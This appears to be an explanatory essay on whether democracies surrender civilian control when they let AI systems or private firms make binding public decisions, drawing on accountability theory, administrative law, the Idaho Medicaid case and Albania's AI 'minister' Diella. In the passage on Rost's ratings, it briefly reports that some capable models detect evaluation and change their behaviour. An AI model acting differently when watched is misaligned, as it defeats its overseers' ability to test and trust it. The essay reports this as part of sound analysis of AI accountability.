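# Delegating Public Decisions to AI Systems and Private Firms: The "Surrender of Civilian Control" Argument

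## What does "surrender of civilian control" mean?

"Surrender of civilian control" is a label for a family of arguments against letting AI systems, or the private firms that build and run them, make decisions that bind the citizens of a democracy. These decisions range from welfare payments and prison sentences to the use of military force. Proponents hold that a government gives away a power belonging to its citizens when it delegates these decisions. They object to the delegation itself, so they think the objection holds even when the machine decides well.

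In the older arrangement, for example, an official might read a family's file, conclude that the household earns too much, and stop its benefit payment. The family can ask her why. If her answer is bad, they can appeal to her superior or to a tribunal, and either can reverse her decision. Voters didn't elect her, but they can vote out the governor to whom the head of her agency answers.

Now suppose the agency has bought a model from a vendor (a private firm that supplies or operates a system for government), and the model's score ends the family's payment. The official at the counter can read the score but may not know what produced it. The vendor's engineers may know, but they may not owe the family an explanation, and the firm may guard the model as a trade secret. Voters can still remove the governor, who may understand the model no better than the official does, and the family can still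 go to court. But no one in the agency made the decision and can give the reasons for it.

Something close to this happened in Idaho. Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) there, described the case on 16 May at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023). Because of a flaw in an automated system, Idaho's Medicaid programme, a public health insurance scheme, had denied funds to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Eppink testified that they could not challenge the decisions because they had no access to the proprietary system behind them. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarises his testimony. Eppink was not a neutral witness, as the committee invited him because of his part in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the lawsuit over the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho's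 *U.S. Congress to Hear Testimony about ACLU Idaho Medicaid Lawsuit* (2023) refers to the same case. The lawsuit also complicates his point, because the people affected could go to court, although doing so took a civil liberties organisation and a class action.

### From the armed forces to every public decision

In its original sense, civilian control means that elected civilians and the people they appoint command the armed forces. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, traces the American version to the framers' experience of British military power. The framers feared that whoever held the means of mass violence would use them to impose their will on everyone else. The Constitution makes an elected civilian, the president, commander in chief, and it gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise, support and regulate the forces.

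According to an influential model that the article *No Right to Be Wrong* examines, politicians who answer to the public have "the right to be wrong" about the use of force. Those politicians decide when to fight, even if officers know more about fighting. The argument for extending civilian control to AI relies on the same idea. Even if an AI system predicts fraud better than any official, on this view that gives it no authority. Yet *No Right to Be Wrong* reports that Americans defer heavily to the military's judgement about when to use force. They might defer to software as well, but that is a guess the research did not test.

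Brooks contrasts two classic answers to whether expert decisions can be cleanly separated from political ones. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), wanted politicians to leave the use of force to a professional officer corps, while officers left politics and strategy to the politicians. Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), thought military decisions were inherently political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together. People disagree about AI in much the same way. Someone who regards scoring benefit claims as a technical job will see little harm in giving it to a contractor, but will see a transfer of power if they think the score contains a political choice, such as how many honest claimants to cut off by mistake to catch one cheat.

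Scholars who study how civilian control of the military erodes have mostly studied coups. *Erosion by Deference* (2021) instead examines elected officials who voluntarily delegate to military officers some of the authority that voters entrusted to them. Critics of AI need this voluntary sense of "surrender", because AI systems do not take power by force. Officials hand over authority when an agency signs a contract or a minister comes to rely on a dashboard. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier describes AI as gradually transforming government, largely without the public's notice or consent.

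Beyond the military, civilian control means the public's control of all binding public decisions. This stretches the word "civilian", since the benefits official and the vendor's engineers are all civilians. One reason to look past the armed forces, Brooks argues, is that they no longer hold a near-monopoly on mass coercion, now that cyberattacks, AI-made disinformation and a few extremely rich individuals also have that power. Civilian control in the narrow, military sense also guarantees little, because generals can obey a president who answers to nobody. After President Trump dismissed a string of senior officers in 2025, Brooks concluded, in an essay about threats to democracy, that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military".

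### Accountability and the ideas around it

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office, or even a journalist. The relationship has three elements.

- Information: the actor must tell the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it.
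- Debate: the forum can question the actor and challenge the answers.
- Consequences: the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may suffer for it, through a fine, a forced resignation or public disgrace.

Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, though not on their actual use. Without that possibility, an actor is merely supplying information.

Transparency therefore falls short of accountability. If a vendor published its model's code and error rates, a forum could use them, but nobody would have to examine them and the vendor would not have to answer for them. A forum can also hold an actor to account without being its superior. In politics, an agent who exercises a power is often accountable to the principal who delegated it, as a minister is to a parliament. But a court can call the welfare official to account even though it delegated nothing to her. Similarly, a vendor could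 be accountable to a court or an auditor even though no citizen appointed it.

Bovens was writing about the European Union, and his actors are people and organisations, so software fits the definition poorly. A language model can generate an explanation on request, and a court can order an agency to switch a system off, but the software has no job, money or reputation to lose. The consequences have to fall on the official who relied on it, the agency that bought it or the firm that sold it.

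In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used Bovens's elements to rate several existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost rated accountability as strong for the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must submit evidence and report problems, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can withdraw a product's authorisation. Rost rated accountability as strained for the risk scores that some American courts consult in sentencing, because trade secrecy blocks the information and the developer faces no structured forum. These are one analyst's ratings, and the medical case concerns a regulator's control over AI products, which is easier than holding an AI system to account for the regulator's own decisions. The sentencing tools are simple enough to audit, and a legislature could fix the laws and missing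 institutions that prevent it. Rost is more pessimistic about the most capable models, some of which detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so that full access to their files is no longer enough to ensure accountability.

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) argues that in national security, classification already hides many of a government's most serious decisions from the public, and that AI adds to the secrecy.

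Unlike accountability, which examines past conduct, deliberation takes place before a binding decision. It is the public exchange of reasons, as when a legislature debates the income limit for a benefit. Automation can take choices out of that debate. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* cites research on COMPAS, a commercial program that forecasts reoffending. The research found a bias towards jail over bail for defendants awaiting trial. The program gives reducing reoffending priority over sparing people needless detention. Legislators could debate how to weigh those harms, but the program's design had largely settled the matter before any judge considered a case.

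Representation means acting for others under their authority and answering to them for it. A model that predicted voters' opinions perfectly might match those opinions more closely than their governor does, but it would not represent the voters in this sense, because they never authorised it and cannot hold it accountable.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding, even when they disagree. Even a perfectly accurate decision can lack legitimacy. Rost ties legitimacy to reasons that the people bound by a decision can understand and assess. A family might accept a cut it thinks is mistaken if it can see the rule and knows it can vote out the people who wrote it.

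An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely shapes, a decision about people. The term covers a fixed rule that compares income with a limit, a machine-learning model that scores the likelihood of fraud, and a language model that reads a case file and drafts the refusal. The definition includes software that largely shapes decisions because an official who signs off on every recommendation within seconds is not really making the decisions.

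### The argument in four premises

In general form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Binding public decisions belong to people whom the public can authorise, question and remove.
2. Handing those decisions to AI systems or private firms weakens the public's power to authorise, question and remove.
3. Human review, contracts and courts do not make good the loss.
4. The transfer is hard to reverse.

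Therefore a democracy should refuse such transfers or limit them tightly, even when the results are good.

The opening premise is normative, and most supporters of democracy would accept some version of it, although every modern state relies on unelected officials. Whether delegation weakens the public's powers is more a question of fact, and the answer can vary by system. A simple program with published rules might leave a family better able to contest a cut in its benefits than an evasive official did.

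The argument depends mostly on the claim that human review, contracts and courts fail to repair the damage. If one of them does repair it, a government has good reason to require that remedy and keep the system. The claim about reversal affects how cautious a government should be, since it can experiment more freely with changes it can undo. Undoing a change becomes harder once the experienced staff have left and only the vendor knows how the system works.

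Newcomers tend to find the phrase "even when the results are good" odd. It carries over from the military case the idea that civilians have a right to be wrong. If authority came from competence, generals would decide whether to go to war. But a family whose payment arrives on time because a machine works has still benefited, and the critic has to show that the loss of control outweighs that benefit. The conclusion is also open to interpretation, since "tightly limit" could mean banning AI from sentencing altogether or requiring a named official to write down the reason before any payment is stopped.

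Jacob Siegel, a writer and Army veteran, made an early version of much of this argument at the same Senate hearing where Eppink spoke. The American Mind's *Black-Boxing Democracy* is adapted from his testimony. Siegel had deployed to western Afghanistan in 2012, where he saw the US military devote its effort to databases and "predictive analysis" meant to forecast ambushes and roadside bombs. The official measures of success increasingly failed to reflect what was happening on the ground. He said "we had outsourced the most fundamental responsibilities of statecraft to machines" by translating political questions into the language of data. He warned that the wider changes AI was bringing to American self-government "may soon become irreversible", which is close to the fourth premise.

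The testimony is thin evidence. It is one soldier's interpretation of a failed war, and the databases he saw were very different from today's models. It also describes something subtler than delegation. If Siegel is right, commanders still gave the orders but no longer understood what they were deciding. He also did not draw the argument's conclusion. He thought that giving up AI would cede the field to China, and he mainly feared that officials would use AI to censor citizens, which is a worry about a government with too much control. According to Gibson Dunn's account of the hearing, Senator Rand Paul similarly was more concerned about the concentration of power than about the technology.

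The Stimson Center's more recent paper shares the worry but proposes a different remedy. It argues that AI-mediated decisions are legitimate only if they stay under identifiable human authority and people can contest them. It also says that schools must teach Americans to use AI without surrendering their own judgement. The paper calls for a federal law requiring an identifiable person to review life-altering decisions and document the reasons for approving or rejecting them. This proposal assumes that human review can work, so one can accept the first two premises and still favor reform.

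### Who is surrendering to whom?

In a dispute between a government and a technology firm, people can use the phrase to criticize either side. A state that depends on a firm may lose control of its own decisions. Brooks's example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which the US military uses for services from sailors' internet access to Army command and control. Musk, whom no voters had elected to make such decisions, declined to provide the service in Crimea during a planned attack, and Ukrainian forces had to do without it.

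But a firm that restricts how the state uses its AI may be taking control that the state never gave it. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic was resisting a Pentagon demand to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit promoting American leadership in AI, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) at the time that the company's position undermined civilian control of the military and democratic accountability. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible", since missile makers do not tell the armed forces which targets to hit.

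The two complaints are closely related. Leamer and the critics of delegation both start from the premise that decisions about force belong to people who answer to voters. Leamer sees the threat in the company's conditions, while the critics see it in the state's reliance on the company's product. That reliance turns a contract term into something like a veto, since a supplier's refusal has little force when the buyer can easily go elsewhere.

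Either side could win such a dispute and leave the public no better able to question anyone. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) warn against assuming that the Pentagon or Anthropic is acting in the public's interest. They argue that the remedy for people who object to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare is new law. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, an essay at Tech Policy Press, argues that democratic institutions should make decisions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but allows that safeguards built into a product could complement the military's own oversight. Both proposals need a legislature that is willing to act and understands the technology well enough to write effective limits.

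## When may a democratic government delegate its decisions?

The argument starts from the premise that only people whom the public can authorise, question and remove should make binding public decisions. John Locke defended a strict version of this premise for lawmaking in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He argued that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because that power comes from the people, who granted it "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". A parliament that appointed a substitute would subject citizens to laws made by someone they never chose.

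Locke's limit on delegation applies only to the power to make laws. He expected other people to apply them, and he wanted citizens to live under "promulgated standing Laws, and known Authoris'd Judges". A legislature that sets an income limit for a benefit and lets officials check the payslips has kept its lawmaking power, and the same seems true if a program checks them. The case is harder for a model that learns from past claims, finding a pattern that separates those officials refused from those they paid. If an agency then refuses new claims because they match the pattern for refusals, the pattern works as a rule that no legislature enacted and claimants can't look up.

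Modern states delegate a great deal anyway. Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1921) that bureaucracy spread because of its "purely technical superiority", since trained, salaried officials work faster and more predictably than local notables who govern in their spare time. But the political master then faces the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert". Weber thought this held for every kind of master, including a people that can call referendums and dismiss officials. Officials widen the gap by keeping their knowledge secret, and once a state depends on them it can hardly do without them. A political leader who relies on an AI model without understanding how it works is in much the same position as Weber's political master.

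Weber also wrote that a system of "rationally debatable" reasons stands behind every bureaucratic act. The official has either applied a rule or weighed ends against means, and a citizen can dispute either. Weber mentioned a caricature of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops out a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. He suggested that lawyers of his day angrily rejected this picture perhaps because a fully bureaucratic justice would come close to it.

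### The chain from voters to the official

In a typical parliamentary system, voters elect a legislature, the legislature empowers a minister, the minister directs an agency, and the agency instructs the official who decides a family's claim. Colin McCubbins, an engineer at Google, calls this arrangement a "daisy-chain" in *Computational Environments as Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*. He points out that each principal has too little time and information to oversee its agent properly.

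Taken literally, the opening premise would rule out this chain even without software, because voters did not choose the official and cannot remove her. A defender of the premise therefore needs a weaker reading, on which the public controls a decision if each agent in the chain answers to a principal who can question and replace it.

Principals can keep control of delegated power in several ways. They can set limits in advance, as when a statute fixes the income limit and procedural law requires the agency to give reasons. They can monitor through audits and hearings ("police patrols" in political science) or wait for complaints from the people affected ("fire alarms"). Fire alarms require less effort from a legislature because claimants do the monitoring, but they work only if claimants can tell that something has gone wrong. Finally, a principal can revoke the power by amending the statute,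 dismissing the official or cancelling the contract.

Some of these tools work badly on software, which punishment cannot deter. McCubbins notes that patrols need staff who can read the code. A complaint may reach the legislature and still achieve little. If even the engineers cannot tell why a model refused a claim, overseers may have to choose between keeping the system and scrapping it. McCubbins therefore relies mainly on limits set in advance. He wants governments to run algorithms on standard infrastructure that controls which data the algorithms use and how agencies deploy them.

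Suppose, for illustration, that each link in the chain carries out its principal's wishes in 90% of cases. The share of cases in which every link does so is the product of the separate figures, so it falls as the chain gets longer.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Calculation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Four human links, from voters to official | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | about 66% |
| The same chain with a vendor and a model added | 0.9 multiplied by itself across six links | about 53% |
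| A system replaces the last two human links with one 95% link | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 | about 77% |

So automation can lengthen the chain or shorten it. The chain works worse than before if an agency buys a model and keeps all its old layers, and better if a minister's instructions go straight into a reliable system. Two 90% links deliver 81%, so replacing both with a single system is an improvement if that system delivers more than 81%. If a vendor comes between the minister and the system as another 90% link, the figure drops from 77% to about 69%, which is still slightly better than the human chain.

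Multiplying the figures assumes that the links fail independently, meaning that a failure at one link does not change the chance of failure at the next. In practice, failures often occur together. A badly drafted statute, for example, may confuse the minister, the agency and the official about the same claims. If all four human links failed on the same 10% of claims, fidelity would stay at 90%, and if their failures never coincided, it would fall to 60%. The calculation also leaves out repair, as when an official corrects her agency's mistake.

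A thousand officials who each get 5% of claims wrong will tend to make mistakes across different kinds of families, while one model with the same error rate may wrongly decide claims from the same kind of family every time, such as those with irregular wages.

Fidelity also differs from accountability, because it measures only how often decisions match the voters' instructions. A government could adopt the 77% system and leave the families in the other 23% with nobody who can tell them what happened. Under the 66% chain, more families would suffer errors, but each might have an official to question and a tribunal that could reverse the decision. Someone who cares only about results would choose the 77% system. Critics of delegation think the choice involves more than results, and their best-developed reasons come from an older dispute about private firms.

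### Can a firm act in the public's name?

Most complaints about privatisation concern performance, such as a contractor cutting corners or a contract rewarding the wrong thing. Alexander Volokh's *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) explains why some critics want a different kind of objection. If the objection to private prisons is that a study found worse conditions in them, it might no longer apply once another study finds better conditions or the government writes a better contract. An objection that applies even when contractors perform well has to show that something is wrong with private provision itself.

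In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel oppose private prisons and mercenaries. They argue that punishment condemns a crime on behalf of the political community, and that only the community's own agents can deliver that condemnation. In their view, even if a private jailer does everything the state asks, his conduct does not count as the state carrying out its order, so it fails to achieve what justified the use of force.

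The answer then depends on what makes an official's act the state's own. According to Volokh's account of their 2024 book, *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel set two conditions. The official must belong to a community of practice whose members work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to step in and change how that community works. Obedience alone cannot be enough, because orders leave room for discretion.

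Dorfman and Harel (2015) make a milder claim about services other than punishment and war. In *Against Privatization as Such*, they argue that contracting out cuts the link between citizens and decisions and so erodes citizens' sense of shared responsibility. A government might weigh this harm and still decide to contract out rubbish collection.

*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) extends the argument to software, holding that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as decisions in the public's name. An AI system may be unusually open to political direction, which is one of the argument's two conditions, because an agency can sometimes change a model's instructions in an afternoon, while retraining a thousand officials takes much longer. The other condition, membership of a community of practice, is harder to meet. A model trained on an agency's past decisions reproduces what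 its officials once agreed on, but it takes no part in their debates about whether that agreement should stand.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, starts from Kant's idea that a person is free when her ability to form and pursue plans does not depend on someone else's private will. On this view, a state can make rules without violating that freedom only if its decisions express a will that all citizens share. In *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics*, Cordelli (2024) answers a reader who asked whether applicants for benefits would have more power if they could choose among twenty competing firms to assess their eligibility. She replies that applicants could escape a bad assessor more easily, but they would still depend on the private judgement of whichever firm they chose.

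Another of her cases involves no firm. Voters instruct lawmakers to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. The lawmakers pass it only because wealthy donors have promised them favours. The law creates the jobs, but the donors then change their minds and give nothing. The voters got what they asked for, which is perfect fidelity in the terms of the invented chain. Cordelli still objects that the lawmakers carried out the donors' will, because the donors' wishes were the reason they acted. Since nobody can inspect an official's motives, she would rely on institutional stand-ins such as secure tenure and limits on lobbying.

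Cordelli also considers a robot that makes the rules. Some republican philosophers define freedom as the absence of anyone's arbitrary power to interfere. If the robot is not an agent, that definition seems to permit its rule, because no one would hold such power. Cordelli treats this as a defect in the definition. In her view, citizens need an active part in shaping the law, and even a popular vote could not validly hand them over to an autocrat. Locke's argument is more permissive, because he held that only the people may decide who makes their laws, so they could presumably choose badly.

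Besides her philosophical argument, Cordelli makes testable claims about outsourcing. She argues that the more a government outsources, the more it depends on firms that can threaten to take their resources elsewhere. It also loses the staff and information it needs to choose contractors and enforce terms. On this loss of control, she cites Jon Michaels's *Constitutional Coup* (2017) and Paul Verkuil's *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007). Citizens who seldom deal with public institutions may also stop keeping watch over them. These effects build up across many contracts, so an agency that judges each purchase separately will miss them.

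### Officials drift too

The obvious reply is that someone has to exercise discretion, and public officials also have private motives and blind spots. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by bureaucrats faces a challenge similar to the one she raises against firms. Cordelli concedes much of this, saying that mandates and chains of delegation cannot legitimise some of the discretion officials exercise. She proposes that expert officials continue to draft an agency's rules, but that randomly chosen citizens be able to veto them when the agency has ignored considerations raised at public hearings.

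If, as that concession implies, the chain from voters does not fully legitimise a human official's discretion, a critic cannot object to AI merely because its decisions have the same flaw. The critic has to show that using software widens the gap in legitimacy.

Dorfman and Harel accept as public even agencies that the law shields from political direction, and Volokh challenges them on this. They answer that such an agency holds a mandate from the public and has no right of its own to resist, whereas a contractor has acquired a right against the state. Volokh asks what a government can do when either one refuses an instruction. If a contractor refuses, the government can wait for the contract to run out, or break it and pay damages. To overrule an agency, it must get the statute amended, which may well be harder. Volokh has the stronger argument on practical control, at least where another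 supplier is available.

He also thinks critics underrate contracts. A government can insist on public-law standards, on a right to intervene in the firm's decisions and on a right to cancel without damages, and some firm will agree if the price is right. Dorfman and Harel call the idea of private employees who meet their conditions "fantastic", but they allow that it is possible in principle. Volokh concludes that their real target is any organisation without the right structure, whether public or private. (He describes his own outlook as Lockean and instrumentalist, so he was never likely to be an easy convert.)

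Cordelli's problem of control is a stronger answer to him than the claim about acting in the public's name. An agency can make little use of a right to intervene if it has nobody left who can read the contractor's reports and notice a breach. So whether contracts protect the public depends on how much expertise each government has kept, which has to be checked agency by agency.

### What administrative law would ask of an AI system

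Administrative law, which governs public agencies, developed to deal with agents who know more than those they act for. Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, draws on it for AI in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025). He recommends delegating only for specific and limited purposes, marking some areas as off limits, requiring reasons and a fixed process, and giving the public a say. He was writing about AI systems that help to govern AI, and he calls the analysis preliminary, but little in the list is specific to that setting. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes similar conditions for public agencies and adds records thorough enough for a court to review and human accountability that stays visible as systems grow.

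The US government already faces this question. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

Caputo sorts administrative decisions into three types to determine where AI belongs. AI suits high-volume decisions that apply fairly definite criteria to individual cases, such as benefit claims. In technical rulemaking, such as setting air-quality standards, it can help people understand the record but cannot settle the scientific uncertainty. Choices between competing values, such as privacy and security, need democratic approval that no technical system can supply. He warns that using a system to make these choices makes a political decision look neutral.

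The sorting is sensible, but one system can contain more than one type of decision. For example, setting the cut-off score in a system that checks benefit claims for fraud means weighing the harm of flagging honest claimants against that of missing fraudulent ones. An agency that classifies the whole system as routine work, because scoring claims looks routine, will delegate that value choice without noticing. An AI system can therefore meet the requirement of a limited purpose only if people have first identified the political choices within it and made those choices themselves.

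The requirement to give reasons is harder to meet. Courts expect an agency's actual reasons, not a plausible justification made up afterwards. A program that compares income with a published limit meets this requirement easily, because the comparison is the reason. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a refusal, which is more than many families now get from a form letter, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the refusal. Caputo suggests checking every citation against the file and testing whether the stated factors really change the outcome in similar cases. He also points out that officials invent justifications too, and that nobody can observe their reasoning directly. The comparison is fair, but it supports using a model only if the model has passed such tests.

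Agencies can keep good records on their AI systems. Caputo proposes a dossier for each system that documents its purpose, data, test results, changes and responsible officials. If an update materially changed how a system decided, for example by shifting the approval rate for disability claims, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change, because it would in effect have amended its rule. This partly answers Locke's worry about rules that nobody enacted. Courts would then presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit, though claimants could still point to specific flaws. Uniformity also makes bias easier to correct, because a correction to a shared model applies to every later case it handles, whereas correcting one biased official does not change how her colleagues decide.

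But an audit mostly measures fidelity. Learning that the system is right 95% of the time does little to help a family that has lost its payment. The family needs to know why its claim failed and who can correct the mistake.

No AI system can meet the remaining conditions by itself. Members of the public have to participate themselves, though software could explain a draft rule to them or sort their comments. Help with sorting would be useful, since the US Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 comments during its three-year revision of one air-pollution limit. A person also has to answer for the result. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that agencies can use AI legitimately provided that everyone responsible answers to elected officials. It calls arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks" and attributes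 them to design decisions, which an agency could make differently.

Naming a person responsible for an AI system's decisions is easiest when that person can read each output before it takes effect. AI agents remove this check because they carry out a series of actions across several computer systems. An agent might query a tax database, write to an employer and close a claim before any official looks at the file. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), findings about chatbot accountability do not carry over to agents. The paper's review of public-administration research found no study of agents.

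## Can citizens be represented, and can they deliberate, when a machine decides?

Even if an agency names a person who answers for everything its software does, the citizens bound by its decisions may have had no part in them. In a democracy, citizens normally choose representatives to act for them and can join the public argument that comes before a law. Some political philosophers think that handing decisions to machines damages both kinds of participation.

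### What a representative does

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin noticed that theorists used "representation" for quite different relationships. For Thomas Hobbes, someone represents you if you have authorised them to act, so that their acts count as yours. For other writers, a representative is someone who must face voters at the end of the term and can be removed by them. Pitkin thought both accounts left out what a representative is supposed to do while in office. In her view, a representative acts in constituents' interests and stays responsive to them. Representatives may use their own judgement, but they owe constituents an explanation when they go against their wishes.

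A machine can pass the authorisation test fairly easily, because a parliament could give legal force to its output, just as many laws tie pensions to a price index. Nobody thinks the index represents pensioners, so the test seems too weak to show that a machine represents citizens. The machine itself can't be held to account, because software has nothing to lose.

It is less clear whether software can act in others' interests. Software that picks contractors could serve taxpayers better than a bribed official does. Its operators could adjust it when the public complains, but then the operators, rather than the software, are responding to the public, and if they ignore the complaints the software does not change. A system that gathered citizens' views every night and changed its own behaviour by morning would come closer to what Pitkin had in mind, and a language model could supply the explanation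 she requires. Someone would still have to decide whose views the system collects and how much each counts, and citizens would need a way to challenge that person.

Pitkin also discussed symbolic representation, as when a flag or a monarch stands for a nation. A symbol works if people accept it, and a leader can win that acceptance by stirring people's feelings without serving their interests.

### Albania's AI minister

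Albania was the first country to give an AI system the title of cabinet minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, called Diella, on 11 September 2025, with an avatar that looks like a woman in Albanian folk dress. According to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, Diella is State Minister for Artificial Intelligence and is meant to oversee public procurement. The EU had repeatedly criticised corruption in Albanian tenders. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama planned to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually, which he said would remove the opportunities for bribery. He first raised the idea of a digital minister publicly that summer, after his party had won the general election, so voters had not authorised it.

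People control Diella at every point. Albania's information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*), and Rama is directly responsible for it, according to the broadcaster DW. A week after the launch, the avatar appeared on the screens in parliament and said, in words a person presumably wrote, that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The actor whose face was used for Diella later told DW that she had worried about what the avatar would say there.

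By Pitkin's standards, Diella is mostly a symbol. Its costume stands for the nation, and its lack of relatives or a bank account stands for honesty. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that within a year the agency that developed Diella came under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, which weakened the symbol. The investigation doesn't establish guilt, but it points to a weakness in the plan, because taking discretion from procurement officials gives more of it to whoever builds and maintains the software.

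Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out parts of two presidential decrees, one appointing the prime minister and the other his cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law, and that this bypassed the safeguards for appointing ministers. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected the request by a majority. Its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, deals mostly with whether the Court could hear the case. The Court found that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister, so it wasn't a general rule open to review. It also found that the members weren't a party to any conflict between branches of government, and that there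 was no actual office-holder whose eligibility it could check.

The Court did state one principle, that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It published its full reasons a month later, and Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes them. The majority described Diella as an instrument for processing data in tenders. They reasoned that the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it because it is a program without legal capacity. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

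Although the opposition lost the case, much of its argument succeeded. If Diella is only an instrument, it cannot hold the power to award a contract, and a losing bidder can reasonably ask which official did. The decrees remain in force, however, so the government can still present an instrument as a minister. The Lowy Institute's *Albania’s AI-generated minister* quotes one observer's joke that this could let the government "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions.

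Fourteen months after the launch, fully automated procurement was still an ambition. Rama said in Paris in November 2026 that Albania was aiming for it, according to 24 ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later he presented a new centralised system in which AI "will analyse risk", according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). That sounds more like advising than deciding. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon. Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Diella could do that if the system leaves a record of every bid and score that outsiders can inspect. Bidders and auditors would need that record to check decisions, and Diella's title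 does not provide it.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

The philosopher John Danaher set out the best-known case against government by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions, and so shape how officials and citizens can deal with one another. An official may still formally approve the decisions in such a system.

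1. Governing by algorithm means relying on systems whose workings are opaque.
2. People cannot understand or contest a decision, or take an informed part in making it, if its workings are opaque to them.
3. A decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can do these things.
4. So government by opaque algorithms lacks legitimacy.

Danaher modelled this on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that people can reasonably refuse to obey a procedure whose grounds they cannot assess, even when the experts are right. Danaher didn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. A short-staffed tax authority, for instance, might collect far more revenue if software chose which returns to audit. But he was fairly pessimistic, doubting that societies would either resist such benefits or find a way to keep meaningful human participation alongside them.

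The argument's first step is too broad. The sociologist Jenna Burrell has distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by most people's inability to read code, and by the mathematics of machine learning, which even specialists may be unable to follow. A government can end secrecy by publishing the system. A program that compares income with a published limit needn't be opaque in any of these ways. The argument therefore applies only to some systems, and a government can avoid the problem it describes by choosing a simpler model.

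Bartek Chomanski, another philosopher, mainly objects to the third step. He argues that, read strictly, it would make most of what governments already do illegitimate, since few people understand how their tax code or central bank works. He proposes a softer version, in which a lack of understanding is a reason to consider a decision less legitimate. A government that wants to use an opaque system would then have to show that the benefits justify it.

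Chomanski also doubts that most citizens would use the understanding they are owed. A single vote rarely changes anything, so learning how an algorithm works is a poor use of a voter's time, especially if the algorithm screens families for child abuse and the voter never expects to be screened. The people who are screened are often poor and have the least time to spare. Chomanski compares this to a city holding a public consultation in a place reachable only by helicopter. The city can't claim to have consulted everyone, even though anyone may attend. This argument supports the critics, because it implies that publishing code does little for the families most affected.

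His evidence about human judges is the most awkward for Danaher. In a 2010 review of research on judicial decisions, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer found that the reasons judges gave were not reliable guides to what had influenced them. In one study of bail, judges mentioned a range of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is common, a defendant loses less insight into the decision than it seems when an opaque program replaces an articulate judge.

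The comparison does weaken the claim that humans are transparent and machines aren't. But stated reasons are useful even when they don't accurately describe how someone reached a decision. If a judge writes that a defendant has no ties to the city, the defendant can disprove that on appeal, and a higher court can then reverse the ruling. A risk score of 7 with no explanation gives the defendant nothing to disprove. This difference would shrink if an agency gave written reasons for each automated decision and agreed to withdraw any decision whose reasons proved false.

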